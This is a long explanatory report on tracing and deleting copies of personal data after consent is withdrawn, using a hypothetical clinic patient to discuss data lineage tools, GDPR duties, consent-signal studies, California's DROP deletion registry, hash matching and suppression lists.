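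Run-time recording captures what actually happened, but it can slow systems down. In experiments by Psallidas and colleagues, tools that relied on databases' detailed query plans added overheads of up to about 18 times. OneProvenance, which Microsoft uses in its data governance product Purview, instead reads a smaller log of when queries start and finish.

An engineering post by Meta (2025) describes a combination of code analysis and run-time recording. Meta's software compares the incoming and outgoing data for a sample of requests. If the same value appears in both, the software reports a data flow with high confidence. If a program turns a list of two religions into the number 2, nothing matches, so the software rates the possible flow as low confidence and sends it to a human reviewer. An agent's retelling of Mira's story would be equally hard to match. Sampling also works better for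 routes that carry millions of requests than for a single email to a journalist, which it could miss. No run-time tool can find transfers made before the organisation switched it on.

Meta's developers then trace the data in rounds. They follow the arrows until the evidence becomes weak, decide which candidates really contain the data, and continue from those. Rejecting a candidate removes everything downstream of it, which saves a lot of work but can lose a whole branch if the decision was wrong. Meta first had to spend several years building an inventory of its millions of tables, models and other data assets. It has since extended the approach. InfoQ (2026) reports that the shared recording library now covers generative AI, and *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) describes a graph with billions of arrows. Meta's post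 gives no figure for how many flows its tools miss.

For Mira's copies, the methods would perform very differently:

| Transfer | Declared | Read from code | Recorded at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database to back-up | Yes, in the back-up schedule | Yes | Yes |
| Database to contractor and charity | Only if staff log it | No, if staff sent the files by hand | Only if the files leave through a monitored system |
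| Database to agent's memory | Unlikely | Shows that the agent can read the table, not whose entry it read | Yes, if the clinic logs what the agent reads and stores |
| Database and agent's memory to email | No | No, because the agent chose what to write | Yes, if the log covers the agent's tools |
| Charity's page to dataset | No | Only in the compiler's own code | The charity's server may log the crawler's visit, but not what happened next |
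| Dataset to model | By the developer | In the developer's training settings | By the developer |

A small clinic could cover the first six copies without Meta's software by keeping a spreadsheet with one line for every disclosure and a log of everything its agent reads and sends.

### PROV and OpenLineage

If the clinic, the contractor and the charity all record lineage in different formats, somebody has to join the records by hand. PROV, a family of standards endorsed by the web standards body W3C, provides a common vocabulary. An entity is a thing such as a photo, an activity is something that uses or produces entities, and an agent is whoever is responsible, including people and organisations as well as AI agents. The data model, *Prov-dm*, also covers the derivation of one entity from another, which is an arrow in the lineage graph. The charity's page, for example, is an entity derived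 from Mira's photo by an activity, the upload, for which the charity is the responsible agent. The vocabulary works for a single photo or a whole table, but somebody still has to make the software record the lineage.

OpenLineage is an open standard for the tools that run data pipelines. When a job starts or finishes, the tool sends an event that lists what the job read and wrote. According to OpenLineage's *Object Model*, a dataset should be a table if the data is in a database, and is often a single file if the data is in cloud storage. The clinic could therefore use OpenLineage to find the right table, but would still have to search it for Mira's data.

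Lists of inputs and outputs can also suggest links between data that don't exist. If one job reads patient stories and staff rotas, then writes a newsletter and a payroll file, pairing every input with every output wrongly suggests that the payroll file contains Mira's story. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* solves this by letting the job's metadata specify which inputs fed each output. The level of detail available to an organisation depends on its other software. For example, according to Collibra's *AWS Glue* documentation, column-level lineage for Amazon's data-processing service is limited to one type of operation.

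### Using lineage to delete

*Forgotten @ Scale* (Goldsteen, Douek and colleagues, 2019) describes an early deletion system that IBM built for a security product with thousands of servers and hundreds of databases. A registry lists every system, the types of data it holds, how long it must keep them and how to start a deletion there. When a request arrives, the software looks up the relevant systems and opens a separate task for each. A small program written for that system then deletes the data and returns evidence, such as a log extract or confirmation that it found no match. The request closes only when every task has finished.

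IBM's registry works like a very detailed record of processing activities. It lists where a person's data could be, and the software checks all those places. This avoids having to track individual records, but each program still has to recognise the person's data. Goldsteen and colleagues criticise tools that only search for a name or email address, because such tools miss data in which codes have replaced the identifiers. Their own system treated every request as covering all of a user's data, whatever the purpose, so a clinic that used it unchanged might delete Mira's medical record along with her story.

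Deletions on this scale take time, and new copies can appear while they run. Facebook's policy allowed up to 90 days, although most deletions were supposed to finish within a day. DELF therefore removed the main item from view immediately, then deleted the linked data. The clinic can do something similar by blocking access to Mira's story as soon as her letter arrives and deleting the entry after tracing the copies.

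Newer systems record lineage in finer detail. *Lightfoot* (2026) presents software that turns a collection of documents into a graph of people and things, which a language model uses to answer questions. The software stores each mention of a name with the passage it came from, so a person stays in the graph only while a remaining passage mentions them. Deleting a document also removes its extracted facts from temporary storage and invalidates summaries that covered it. Somebody still has to know which documents mention Mira. The software partly relies on a similarity score, which can be wrong, to decide whether two names refer to the same person.

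### How gaps compound

Suppose every transfer has a 90% chance of being recorded. The clinic could then trace 90% of copies one transfer away, 81% of those two transfers away, and about 73% of those three away, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The trained model is three transfers from Mira's database entry: from the entry to the charity's page, from the page to the dataset, and from the dataset to the model. To trace 90% of copies at that distance, organisations would have to record about 96.5% of transfers at each step.

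This calculation assumes that the gaps are independent. If they all fall on the same chains, up to 90% of the copies remain traceable. If no two gaps fall on the same chain, 70% do, so 73% is close to the worst case. A second route to a copy makes it much more likely to be found. The clinic can trace the journalist's email either directly from the database or through the agent's memory, which raises its chance of finding the email from 90% to about 98%.

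Mira's model is harder to trace than one would expect from the 73%, because neither the clinic nor the charity has any record of what the crawler did with the page. Without that link, neither the dataset nor the model can be traced from the page, however good the other records are. Organisations can also destroy lineage they once had. Ding and colleagues point out that if an agent condenses its memories without tracking their sources, a later deletion has no record to follow.

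### Recording where data came from

The recipient of a transfer can often record it when the sender cannot. The French data protection authority (CNIL) gives advice on this in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024). An organisation that scrapes the web should keep the domain names and full addresses of the pages it copied. One that reuses a published dataset should record who supplied it and, ideally, give people a way to contact that supplier. If the data came from several sources, the organisation should be able to tell each person which ones supplied their data, or at least list all the sources it used.

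The CNIL says that the organisation must retain the addresses. It bases this on the right of access, which entitles people to any available information about the source of their data. In effect, the CNIL rejects the argument that information is unavailable because the compiler never kept it.

With these records, the charity could send the compiler the address of Mira's page, and the compiler could find the entry even if her name is not in it. This search would miss copies scraped from another website that had reposted the story. If Mira asked the developer where its training data came from, the developer could use its records to identify the compiler. But she would first have to know which developer to ask, and the compiler could tell her only if it had logged who downloaded the dataset.

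### The objection that tracking creates more personal data

A detailed lineage record is itself sensitive. An entry showing that Mira's photo went from the clinic to a journalist reveals that she is a patient, even after the photo is deleted. Meta's run-time tool, for example, temporarily holds samples of data about users' religion in memory to find out where that data goes. An organisation that tracked every record in case somebody withdrew consent would be monitoring everyone, even though only a few people would withdraw.

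Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller whose purposes do not require it to identify people need not keep or collect extra information solely to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it is unable to identify a person, the rights to access and erasure do not apply unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. For example, the CNIL says that the holder of a dataset with blurred faces does not have to keep the original images in case somebody asks for erasure. It adds that respecting people's rights cannot justify overly intrusive methods.

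The CNIL also describes limits to this exemption. A person can provide a photo or a username to help the organisation find their data. An organisation that relies on legitimate interests may also need to offer safeguards, such as an unconditional right to object, that require it to identify the people who use them. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from billions of scraped photos, had not labelled the photos by person, and it told people who wanted erasure to send a picture. Sun and colleagues report that regulators treated this as an obstacle to people's rights and imposed penalties of over €40 million. The penalties also covered other violations, so they are weak evidence of a general duty to label data. But a company whose product identifies people can hardly claim that its purposes do not require identification.

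Article 11 may help the dataset's compiler, but not the clinic, which has to know who Mira is to treat her. The clinic's better option is to keep less in the lineage record. A map of tables contains no patient data. Where the clinic needs to track individual disclosures, it can store a random item number, the recipient and the date, and leave out the name and the story. These entries are still personal data while the clinic can link the number to Mira, but they reveal much less if they leak. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a similar separation, in which an organisation destroys the key to the encrypted content and may keep non-sensitive lineage. The paper does not implement the key destruction or claim that the design satisfies the GDPR.

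The clinic also has to delete the lineage eventually. According to Sun and colleagues, the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for keeping excessive information about erasure requests in its logs. But if the clinic deletes Mira's disclosure records before the charity and the journalist have replied, it will no longer know whom to follow up with. It should set the records to expire when the follow-up ends, and then keep only what it needs to prove that it acted.

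## Telling known recipients

With good records, the clinic now has a short list of recipients it can reach: the mailing contractor, the charity and the journalist. The law requires it to instruct the contractor and inform the other two, but does not specify how. Most organisations would send each recipient a notice. Websites rely on a shared signal that any company can check to see a person's current consent. An organisation can also publish a list of withdrawn items for recipients to download and compare with the data they hold.

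| | Direct notice | Shared signal | Fetched list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The sender | The recipient, by reading the signal | The recipient, by downloading the list |
| What it must contain | Which data, which purpose, the date of withdrawal, what to do and when to reply | The purposes and companies the person now permits | An identifier and a date for each withdrawn item |
| Confirmation of receipt | A reply | Usually none | A download log, which does not show that anyone deleted anything |
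| If the recipient has passed the data on | It must send notices of its own | The next holder must read the signal too | The next holder can use the same list, if its copy still has the identifiers |

### Writing a notice

A notice has to let the recipient find the data without revealing anything new about the person. The clinic can give the charity the address of Mira's page and give the contractor the file name and upload date. Neither needs another copy of the photo or a reminder of her illness. The notice should name the purpose for which she has withdrawn consent, because the charity may lawfully hold other data about her, perhaps because she is a donor.

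The notice also needs a date and a reference number. Under the Proximus judgment, holders must tell both those they supplied with the data and those who supplied them, so the clinic may tell the charity, which then tells the clinic. The reference number lets a holder recognise a notice it has already dealt with. The date matters if Mira later consents again, because a delayed copy of the old notice should not cancel her newer consent.

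A mail server can confirm that a withdrawal notice arrived, but not that anyone read it. Even a reply from the charity proves only that someone saw the notice. The clinic should therefore ask the charity to state what it removed, what it kept and why, and whom it told about the withdrawal. If the charity doesn't answer, the clinic has to follow up.

A list spares the sender this correspondence, but it adds a delay. A recipient that downloads the list every 30 days learns of a withdrawal 15 days late on average. In the Proximus case, Telenet's next update undid the customer's request after 18 days. If Telenet had relied on a monthly download, the update would have had a 40% chance of going out before the download. A list also goes to every recipient, including those that never held a particular person's data. A clinic's list should therefore contain random item numbers instead of patients'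 names, which would disclose health data.

### What controllers say they do

There is little evidence on how often organisations send these notices. The best source is the EDPB's 2025 coordinated action, to which 764 controllers responded. Nine of the 32 authorities conducted formal investigations, and the other 23 only gathered facts. Their shared questionnaire covered topics including how controllers inform recipients of an erasure, but each authority could drop or reword questions.

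The sample is weak. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, but four of the five authorities that contacted the most controllers had response rates between 0.6% and 14%. One suggested reason was that controllers feared an investigation. If so, the worst performers may be missing from the sample. Public bodies supplied 431 of the answers. Most of the controllers that responded had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so many were describing a procedure they had never used.

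None of the seven recurring problems that the EDPB identified concerns recipients, but this is only slightly reassuring, given how little the authorities could check. According to the annex, the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure*, the Czech authority questioned 20 companies, mainly online retailers, which said that they inform all recipients. Only some also tell the customer who those recipients are. Most of the companies handle erasure requests every year, so their answers are better evidence than those of controllers with no experience. But the authority relied on what the companies told it, and it noticed contradictions in their answers on other subjects.

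In Bulgaria, almost 43% of the 23 respondents skipped the questions about recipients because they had received no requests. Twenty of the 23 used no technical tools to process requests, so they would have sent any notices manually.

The German authorities found better methods at some organisations, including templates for notices, regular checks that staff had sent them, and software links that automatically pass deletions to contractors. They also found corporate groups that keep customers' details in one shared system, where deleting data requires checking whether each company still needs it. Some controllers confused withdrawal of consent with objection. A notice that repeats this mistake could lead the recipient to look for compelling grounds to refuse, although such grounds do not justify refusing a withdrawal.

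### Consent signals on the web

Researchers can observe signals directly, so the evidence on them is much better. A web page may load code from dozens of advertising companies, and its visitors give or withdraw consent with a click. Many European sites use the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard from the industry body IAB Europe, to handle these choices. The site's consent software records the visitor's choice in a coded string that lists the permitted purposes and companies. An advertising company's code on the page can retrieve the string from the software, or the site can include it in a request to the company.

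The string describes what an advertiser may do from now on and contains no instruction to delete data it already has. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) describes the resulting gap. After a withdrawal, trackers may stop reading the visitor's device, as the law on device access requires, but unlawfully continue to process the data they collected earlier. The framework, at least in an early version, also did not always carry a refusal between sites. A second site could store the refusal in its own cookie (a small file in the visitor's browser) without changing the consent string that other sites shared.

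In *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a visitor accepts tracking and then revokes consent. They browsed from within the EU between March and June 2024. A researcher looked for each site's revocation option by hand, while software recorded cookies, consent strings and network traffic. They recorded each site on arrival, after accepting and after revoking, then cleared the browser and refused consent from the start for comparison.

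They used the 200 most popular sites, of which 158 were reachable, to test revocation options and cookies. They tested consent strings on 281 sites with recognisable consent software, with 56 from the top 200 and 225 from a random sample of less popular sites. The number of sites they could test varied by question.

| Result | Sites affected | Sites tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors can revoke only by another route, such as browser settings or email | 32 | 158 | 20.3% |
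| Advertising or analytics cookies remain after revocation | 69 | 120 | 57.5% |
| A stored consent string is still positive after revocation | 22 | 136 | 16.2% |
| At least one third party learned of the consent but not of the revocation | 101 | 136 | 74.3% |
| No third party that learned of the consent learned of the revocation | 45 | 136 | 33.1% |

Kancherla and colleagues interpret the 57.5% as sites that kept processing data based on cookies. A cookie left in a browser does not prove that anyone still uses it, and the classification tool can mistake a necessary cookie for an advertising one. But on most sites the number of these cookies was the same after revocation as after acceptance, which suggests that revoking had no effect on them.

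The positive strings are a clearer failure, because an advertiser that checks one will get the wrong answer. In most cases the consent software had not updated the string. One site initially stored a refusal, then changed it to consent when the visitor revoked consent.

The 101 sites are those where third parties received a positive string in a web request and never received a negative one. A site that stops contacting an advertiser after a revocation would also be counted, since the string is sent only with a request. Such a site has stopped sending new data, but the advertiser never learns that it should delete the old data. Stopped contact does not explain the result for 68 of the 101 sites, where third parties that had not learned of the revocation went on setting cookies.

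Some companies may have learned of the revocation in a way the researchers could not see. Advertisers can install an event listener, code that the consent software alerts whenever the visitor's choice changes. Kancherla and colleagues could not track what listeners received, but they found them on only 43 of 163 sites, so listeners cannot explain at least 58 of the 101 failures. Messages between companies' servers would also not be visible from a browser. An advertiser with only the old positive string could still show it to a regulator as apparent proof of consent. The researchers recommend standardising listeners, and ask regulators to decide whether a string in a web request is an acceptable way to inform third parties.

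### Later measurements

More recent studies measure related problems and give little reason to think that signals have become reliable. In the most closely related study, *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular domains from California between August and November 2025. Californian law lets businesses sell or share most data until the person opts out, so the study tested opt-outs, not withdrawn consent.

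Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7% of advertisers never received either of the two standard American consent strings. They measured this on visits made before any opt-out, so the figure shows that most advertisers had no working channel for these strings, not that sites failed to forward a particular refusal. Some advertisers may have received the choice in another format. Of the 176 advertisers whose code checked at least one signal, only 17.9% read the newest string consistently.

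In one experiment, the researchers inserted their own opt-out strings into every page, which ruled out mistakes by the sites. Even among the 20 busiest advertisers that received the strings in more than a very small share of requests, half received them in fewer than 10%. Depending on the method, opting out led 57–64% of sites to load fewer tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to an advertiser, but only 5–7% to stop loading them entirely.

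In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) examined whether visitors can find a way to revoke consent. Among about 500 sites they labelled by hand, 172 had no revocation option they could find and 249 made revocation hard, under a broad definition that includes sites whose first banner does not mention that the visitor can withdraw. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) found third parties setting cookies on over 40% of sites even after the visitor refused. Sites are unlikely to handle withdrawal better than refusal, since a withdrawal has to reach companies that already hold data.

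A browser could also send the signal. Global Privacy Control is a setting that adds an opt-out to every web request. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) argues that when a visitor who once consented returns with this setting on, the site can treat it as a withdrawal. No binding EU rule requires the site to do so.

Signals would work poorly in Mira's case even if every company read them. An advertiser interacts with the visitor's browser repeatedly, but the mailing contractor has no reason to look again at a file it uploaded last year.

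### Interfaces, logs and licences for datasets

Datasets raise a similar problem, because someone who has downloaded one may never return to its source. In its final advice to AI developers, the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends that those who share data notify recipients of erasures where possible, especially in the riskiest cases, using an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data. If that isn't possible, they should at least keep a log of downloads.

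The advice leaves the design of the interface open. A re-user's software could check every night which records the source has deleted, then delete the same ones. Or the source could let re-users query the data without downloading it, so that one deletion removes a record for everyone. The second design is safer because nobody has to act on a message, but it is less convenient for anyone who wants to train a model.

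A download log works best alongside numbered versions of the dataset, which the CNIL also recommends telling re-users about. Suppose Mira's page enters the dataset in version 3 and the compiler removes it in version 5. Only people who downloaded version 3 or 4 need a notice. The log must also include their contact details. A list of IP addresses would show how many people have her story, but the compiler would have no practical way of writing to them.

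The CNIL also considers it good practice for the dataset's licence to require re-users to pass on the effects of an objection, correction or erasure. This would extend notification beyond the recipients the compiler knows. But a licence binds only those who accept it, and somebody has to enforce it. If a re-user posts the dataset elsewhere without the licence, later downloaders have not agreed to its terms, although the GDPR may still apply to them.

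In a July 2024 draft that still circulates, the CNIL advised that web scrapers must keep page addresses. In the final text, it says that the GDPR does not require this and presents it as one way of finding people's data. The charity could therefore send the compiler the exact address of Mira's page and learn that the compiler cannot look it up. Mira would then have to provide her photo to help the search. The CNIL also accepts that an organisation need not keep identifying data just so that people can withdraw later, provided it told them this in advance and they agreed, but the compiler never asked Mira.

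### UK Biobank and ActivityPub

UK Biobank shows how notification can work when the sender has vetted every recipient. It holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers and shares the data with approved researchers. Participants can ask it to stop contacting them, to stop both contacting them and collecting new information about them, or to stop all further use of their data. When someone chooses the last option, UK Biobank sends research projects the participant's code, and the researchers must leave that person out of future analyses, though completed analyses stay as they are.

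The codes differ between projects, so a list reveals no names and is useless to anyone outside the project. This protects participants, but a team that improperly receives another project's file cannot check it against its own list. Researchers have to apply the list to every working file, including those they made before it arrived. UK Biobank has moved most research to its own cloud platform, which leaves fewer copies outside its control.

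ActivityPub, the protocol that Mastodon and similar social networks use to pass posts between independently run servers, works without any vetting. When a user deletes a post, their server sends a Delete message with the post's identifier to other servers likely to have a copy. Each of those servers should first check that the sender owns the post, since otherwise anyone could delete other people's posts. Under the W3C standard, it should then remove its copy, and it may leave a "tombstone" to show that a post once existed.

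"Should" is weaker than "must" in such standards, and W3C acknowledges that this protocol cannot enforce deletion on another server. A server may be offline when the message arrives, or it may run software that ignores deletions. A response confirms only that the server accepted the message. The operator may still have a legal duty to erase the post, but the user would have to discover the copy and find out who runs the server.

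The two systems send rather similar messages. The main difference is that UK Biobank's recipients have signed an agreement and can lose access to valuable data if they break it.

### A clause for the contractor and the charity

The clinic can create a similar obligation, though it has less to threaten people with. It needs different terms for the contractor, which must follow its instructions, and the charity, which makes its own decisions. The contractor's clause might read:

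> When the clinic sends a withdrawal notice, the contractor will stop using the listed items within one working day. Within seven days it will delete them, all copies, and anything made from them that still contains information about the person. It will give the same instruction to every subcontractor that holds them. It will then report what it and each subcontractor deleted, and name the law that requires it to keep anything not deleted. It will not reload the items from an older file.

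The last sentence guards against the kind of automatic update that caught Proximus. For the charity, the clause has to work in both directions, because Mira may write to either organisation:

> If either party learns that a person has withdrawn consent to publication, it will tell the other within one working day, giving the item's reference number. The charity will then take the item down within one working day and erase it, except for anything it has its own legal basis to keep, which it will explain. The charity will record everyone it supplies the item to, including anyone its software sends it to automatically. It will supply the item only to those who accept the same duties, and will forward every withdrawal notice to them within one working day.

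The time limits are suggestions, since the GDPR requires only that erasure happen without undue delay. A fixed number of days gives the clinic a date to start following up. The clinic should also state in both contracts which address receives notices, and occasionally test that address with a made-up item.

Under these clauses, the charity promises in writing to report back and to bind the next recipient, neither of which the GDPR explicitly requires of a charity that receives a notice. If the charity breaks that promise, the clinic can end the partnership or claim for breach of contract. The clauses do not replace anyone's duties under the GDPR, and Mira can rely on her legal rights even if the clinic never signed a contract. The agent sent Mira's story to the journalist without asking for any terms, so the clinic can only send the journalist a notice and request an answer.

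## Central deletion registries and matching lists

The clinic can send notices only to recipients it knows. With a central registry, a person files one request and every registered company has to check its own records for that person, so nobody needs to know in advance who has a copy.

California runs such a registry for data brokers, which state law defines as businesses that knowingly collect and sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. The Delete Act, passed in 2023, requires brokers to register each year and to use the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) operates.

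DROP accepts requests only from California residents, and it doesn't cover clinics, charities or journalists. DROP would matter to someone like Mira if a broker bought a mailing list with her name on it or built a profile of her from the charity's page.

### How a request moves through DROP

The procedure in CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* and its regulations, *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, has eight steps.

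1. The person proves residency through a separate state system, then enters a name, birth date, ZIP code, email address and phone number. They can add the advertising ID of a phone, a vehicle's identification number or the ID of a connected TV.
2. DROP converts these details into hashes. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and the only practical way back from a code to the text is to guess the text and test it.
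3. Each broker downloads the lists that suit its records. Four of the six lists contain a single type of identifier. The other two combine a name with either a birth date and ZIP code or a vehicle number.
4. The broker puts its own records into the same format, for example by converting names to lower case and removing punctuation, and hashes them with the same function.
5. Where the hashes match, the broker deletes the person's data, including anything it has inferred about them. If its records link the identifier to several people, it deletes nothing but must stop selling or sharing data about any of them.
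6. The broker instructs its service providers and contractors to do the same.
7. It reports one of four results for each request: deleted, opted out of sale, exempt or not found. The person can look these up.
8. It keeps enough identifying data to screen new records before it sells or shares them. If a match turns up months later, it deletes the new record and changes its report from "not found" to "deleted".

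A broker that reports a person's data as "deleted" may still keep data that the person gave it directly as a customer, as well as public records and some health data that other laws cover. The regulations also count de-identifying data as deletion.

### The longest lawful delay

Consumers could file requests from January 2026, but brokers did not have to process them until 1 August, seven months later.

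A broker must download its lists at least once every 45 days and then has up to 45 days to process them. If a person files a request just after a download, the broker may not see it for 45 days and may not finish processing it for 90. For at least the first 45 days, the request does not prevent the broker from selling the person's data.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026), which became law in September, cuts both periods to 30 days and the longest delay to 60 days. The bill sets no start date for this change, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

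A broker has no fixed deadline for deleting a person's data from a back-up. It may leave the data there until it restores the back-up to an active system or uses the back-up commercially.

A broker that misses the deadline faces a fine of $200 per request for each day it fails to delete. Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* calculates that a broker that leaves 5,000 matching requests untouched for 45 days could be fined $45 million (5,000 × 45 × $200). This is a theoretical maximum, but it gives any broker that expects CalPrivacy to notice a strong financial reason not to ignore the lists.

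### When the hashes don't match

Standardising removes formatting differences, but it can't correct mistakes or update old addresses. Suppose Mira lives in California and enters these details in DROP: Mira Hansson, born 12 March 1988, ZIP code 94110, and two email addresses, mira.hansson@new.example and hansson.family@mail.example. A broker has five relevant records.

| Broker's record | Whose data it is | Match? | What the broker does |
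|---|---|---|---|
| HANSSON, Mira; 12 March 1988; 94110-2231 | Mira's | Yes | Deletes them |
| mira.hansson@old.example | Mira's, from before she changed her address | No | Keeps them |
| Mira Hanson; 12 March 1988; 94110 | Mira's, with a typing error | No | Keeps them |
| hansson.family@mail.example | Mira's and her brother's | Yes, for two people | Stops selling both people's data, deletes nothing |
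| Mira Hansson; 2 June 1951; 94110 | Her grandmother's | No | Keeps them, correctly |

The missing "s" in the third record prevents a match. According to CalPrivacy's *Working with the data*, the broker hashes the first name, surname, birth date and ZIP code separately, joins the four codes, and hashes the result again. An error in any field gives an unrelated final code, so the broker can't tell that the other three fields agreed. Email matching is just as strict. The broker must leave the dots in, so mirahansson@new.example would not match either, even if her provider delivers mail for both addresses to the same inbox.

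A looser rule would catch more of Mira's data. If three matching fields out of four were enough, the misspelt record would count as a match. But her grandmother's record, which has the same first name, surname and ZIP code, would also match, and the broker would delete the data of someone who never asked. The grandmother may well object, like the claimant in the CRIF case who wanted to stay in a credit agency's database. Mondaq's *California Continues to Expand Data Broker Requirements* reports that CalPrivacy's final regulations require a 100% match, while an earlier version required only 50%.

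The strict matching rule seems right for deletion, which the broker may be unable to reverse, but less obviously right for stopping sales. A mistaken opt-out is easy to undo, so a near match could trigger an opt-out without any deletion, as a shared email address already does. However, brokers can't recognise a near match from a combined hash. DROP would have to publish a separate hash for each field, and anyone could then work out a first name from its hash by trying a list of common names.

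The existing rules offer two partial remedies. Brokers must apply any further standardisation they know will make matches more likely, which might include hashing common spellings of a surname. People can also enter more identifiers, including old email addresses, which improves their chances of a match but gives the state, and brokers in hashed form, more data about them.

### Sign-ups, reported deletions and fines

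CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports more than 300,000 sign-ups by 2 June. By 24 November there were over 600,000, or roughly 1.5% of California's population. The number of registered brokers also rose, from about 580 in June to more than 650 in October.

In early October, CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reported that at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of users, and that at least 100 brokers had done so for 70%. The agency's November figure was an average of more than 200 deletions per user. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on a privacy company's blog, points out that the agency did not explain how it counts a deletion. The counting method could change the total a lot. DROP gives each identifier its own entry and status, so a broker that finds one profile through both an email address and a phone number might report two deletions.

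If each deletion in the average came from a different broker, a typical user has had data deleted by nearly a third of the registered brokers. That would be an impressive result for a few minutes' work, and far more than writing letters could achieve. But brokers report their own results, and they report "not found" both when they never had the data and when a typing error in their record prevented a match. Nobody has published an estimate of how much matching data the brokers missed.

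Brokers were also slow to start. Safar reports in *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* that CalPrivacy said at its August board meeting that only about 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests. This figure is weak evidence about later compliance, because brokers had until mid-September to make their first download.

CalPrivacy announced fines against three data brokers in August and September 2026. Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments* reports that LocateSmarter has to pay $116,490 in a case involving both a failure to register and a handful of consumers' opt-out requests. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts Cybba's fine for failing to register at $52,400. SalesIntel Research agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and also agreed to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

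None of the three fines was for failing to process a DROP request. Starting with registration makes sense because a broker that never registers never downloads the lists, and a missed registration deadline is much easier to prove than a failure to delete one person's record. From January 2028, each broker must undergo an independent audit of its deletions every three years. *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers* (Appel, 2026) covered the agency's proposed audit rules in November.

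### Matching photos

DROP's lists would not find Mira's photo on a website that doesn't name her. For that, a company has to compare the images themselves.

An exact hash of an image file, like the hash of an email address, reliably identifies perfect copies, but saving the photo at a lower quality changes the file and so the whole hash. A perceptual hash is designed to change only slightly when the image changes slightly. PDQ, a perceptual hashing method that Facebook released in 2019, shrinks a photo to a small grey version, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and records them as 256 ones and zeros. Software compares two photos by counting the positions at which their hashes differ. Facebook suggested treating up to 31 differences as a match.

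Resizing or recompressing a photo normally leaves it well within that limit, but heavy cropping or turning the photo on its side can take it outside. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches with other people's photos, so the company faces the same choice as a broker with a misspelt name. But a perceptual hash allows near matches, and a person can compare the two photos before anyone deletes one.

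StopNCII, launched by the British charity SWGfL in 2021, uses this method for intimate images that someone has shared, or threatens to share, without consent. Software on the person's device calculates the hash, so the image never leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which look for matching images on their services and check whether they break the platform's rules. Participation is voluntary, and a website that specialises in such images is unlikely to join.

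The US Take It Down Act of 2025 imposes a legal duty to remove intimate images but creates no shared list of them. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". "Identical" is better read as showing the same picture, because the Act refers to copies of the depiction, not of the file. But a platform could read it as meaning the same file, in which case exact hashes would be enough and a recompressed copy could stay online. Platforms could also argue that "known" means they needn't look for copies nobody has pointed out.

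| | DROP | StopNCII | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Registered data brokers | Companies that chose to join | Platforms for users' posts |
| What they compare | Exact hashes of identifiers | Hashes of images | The Act does not prescribe a method |
| Requests needed | One | One | One per platform |
| Time limit | 90 days at most, 60 from January 2027 | None | 48 hours |
| Sanction | $200 per request per day | None | Action by the Federal Trade Commission |

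Neither image scheme would help Mira, because her photo is not intimate. Even if it were, the Act might not cover a change of mind, since it targets images published without consent and she originally agreed to publication. A similar hash list for ordinary photos would be easy to build but easy to abuse. For example, a politician could submit an embarrassing news photo, and companies that received only its hash could not judge the request until they found a copy.

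### The suppression paradox

Brokers constantly buy new data. If a broker erased every trace of a person, it would not recognise them in next month's delivery and would soon be selling their data again. To prevent this, the broker has to keep a suppression list containing something that identifies each deleted person.

DROP requires even a broker that finds no match to save the person's hashed identifiers, in case it receives their data later. A company with no data on Mira would therefore store a code derived from her phone number because she requested deletion.

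Hashing does not always hide personal details. A US phone number has ten digits, so there are at most 10 billion possibilities, and a good graphics card can hash all of them within seconds. CalPrivacy therefore overstates the protection for phone numbers when it tells consumers in its FAQ that hashing makes their details inaccessible to anyone in the state government. A broker can also hash any email address it already has and check for a match. An image hash that recognises altered copies of a photo carries a different risk, because it has to preserve some information about what the photo looks like.

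The more convincing reply is to limit what companies keep and how they may use it. Under the regulations, a broker may keep only what it needs for suppression, may use it only for that purpose, and may not sell or share the identifiers it receives from DROP. A leaked list of hashed phone numbers would still be much less harmful than the profiles brokers would otherwise rebuild. California has accepted this reasoning for other businesses too. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a law that, from 1 January 2027, extends the general right to deletion to data a business obtained from third parties, and lets the business keep a suppression list so the data stay deleted.

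The registry could instead hold the only copy of the list, and brokers would query it before each sale. This would remove hundreds of local copies, but the registry would learn whom each broker has data about unless the queries were encrypted. Cryptographic methods can find the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest, though they take more computing time and are harder for a small company to run.

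DROP also lets a user cancel a request after 45 days, and brokers learn from their next download which identifiers to remove. Someone who objects to being on any list can do this, but brokers may then collect and sell their data again.

The clinic needs a suppression list too, or a new employee might find the photo in an old folder and upload it again. The upload software could block the photo using only an item number and a perceptual hash, so the list doesn't need to name Mira.

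## Deleting from databases, back-ups and search indexes

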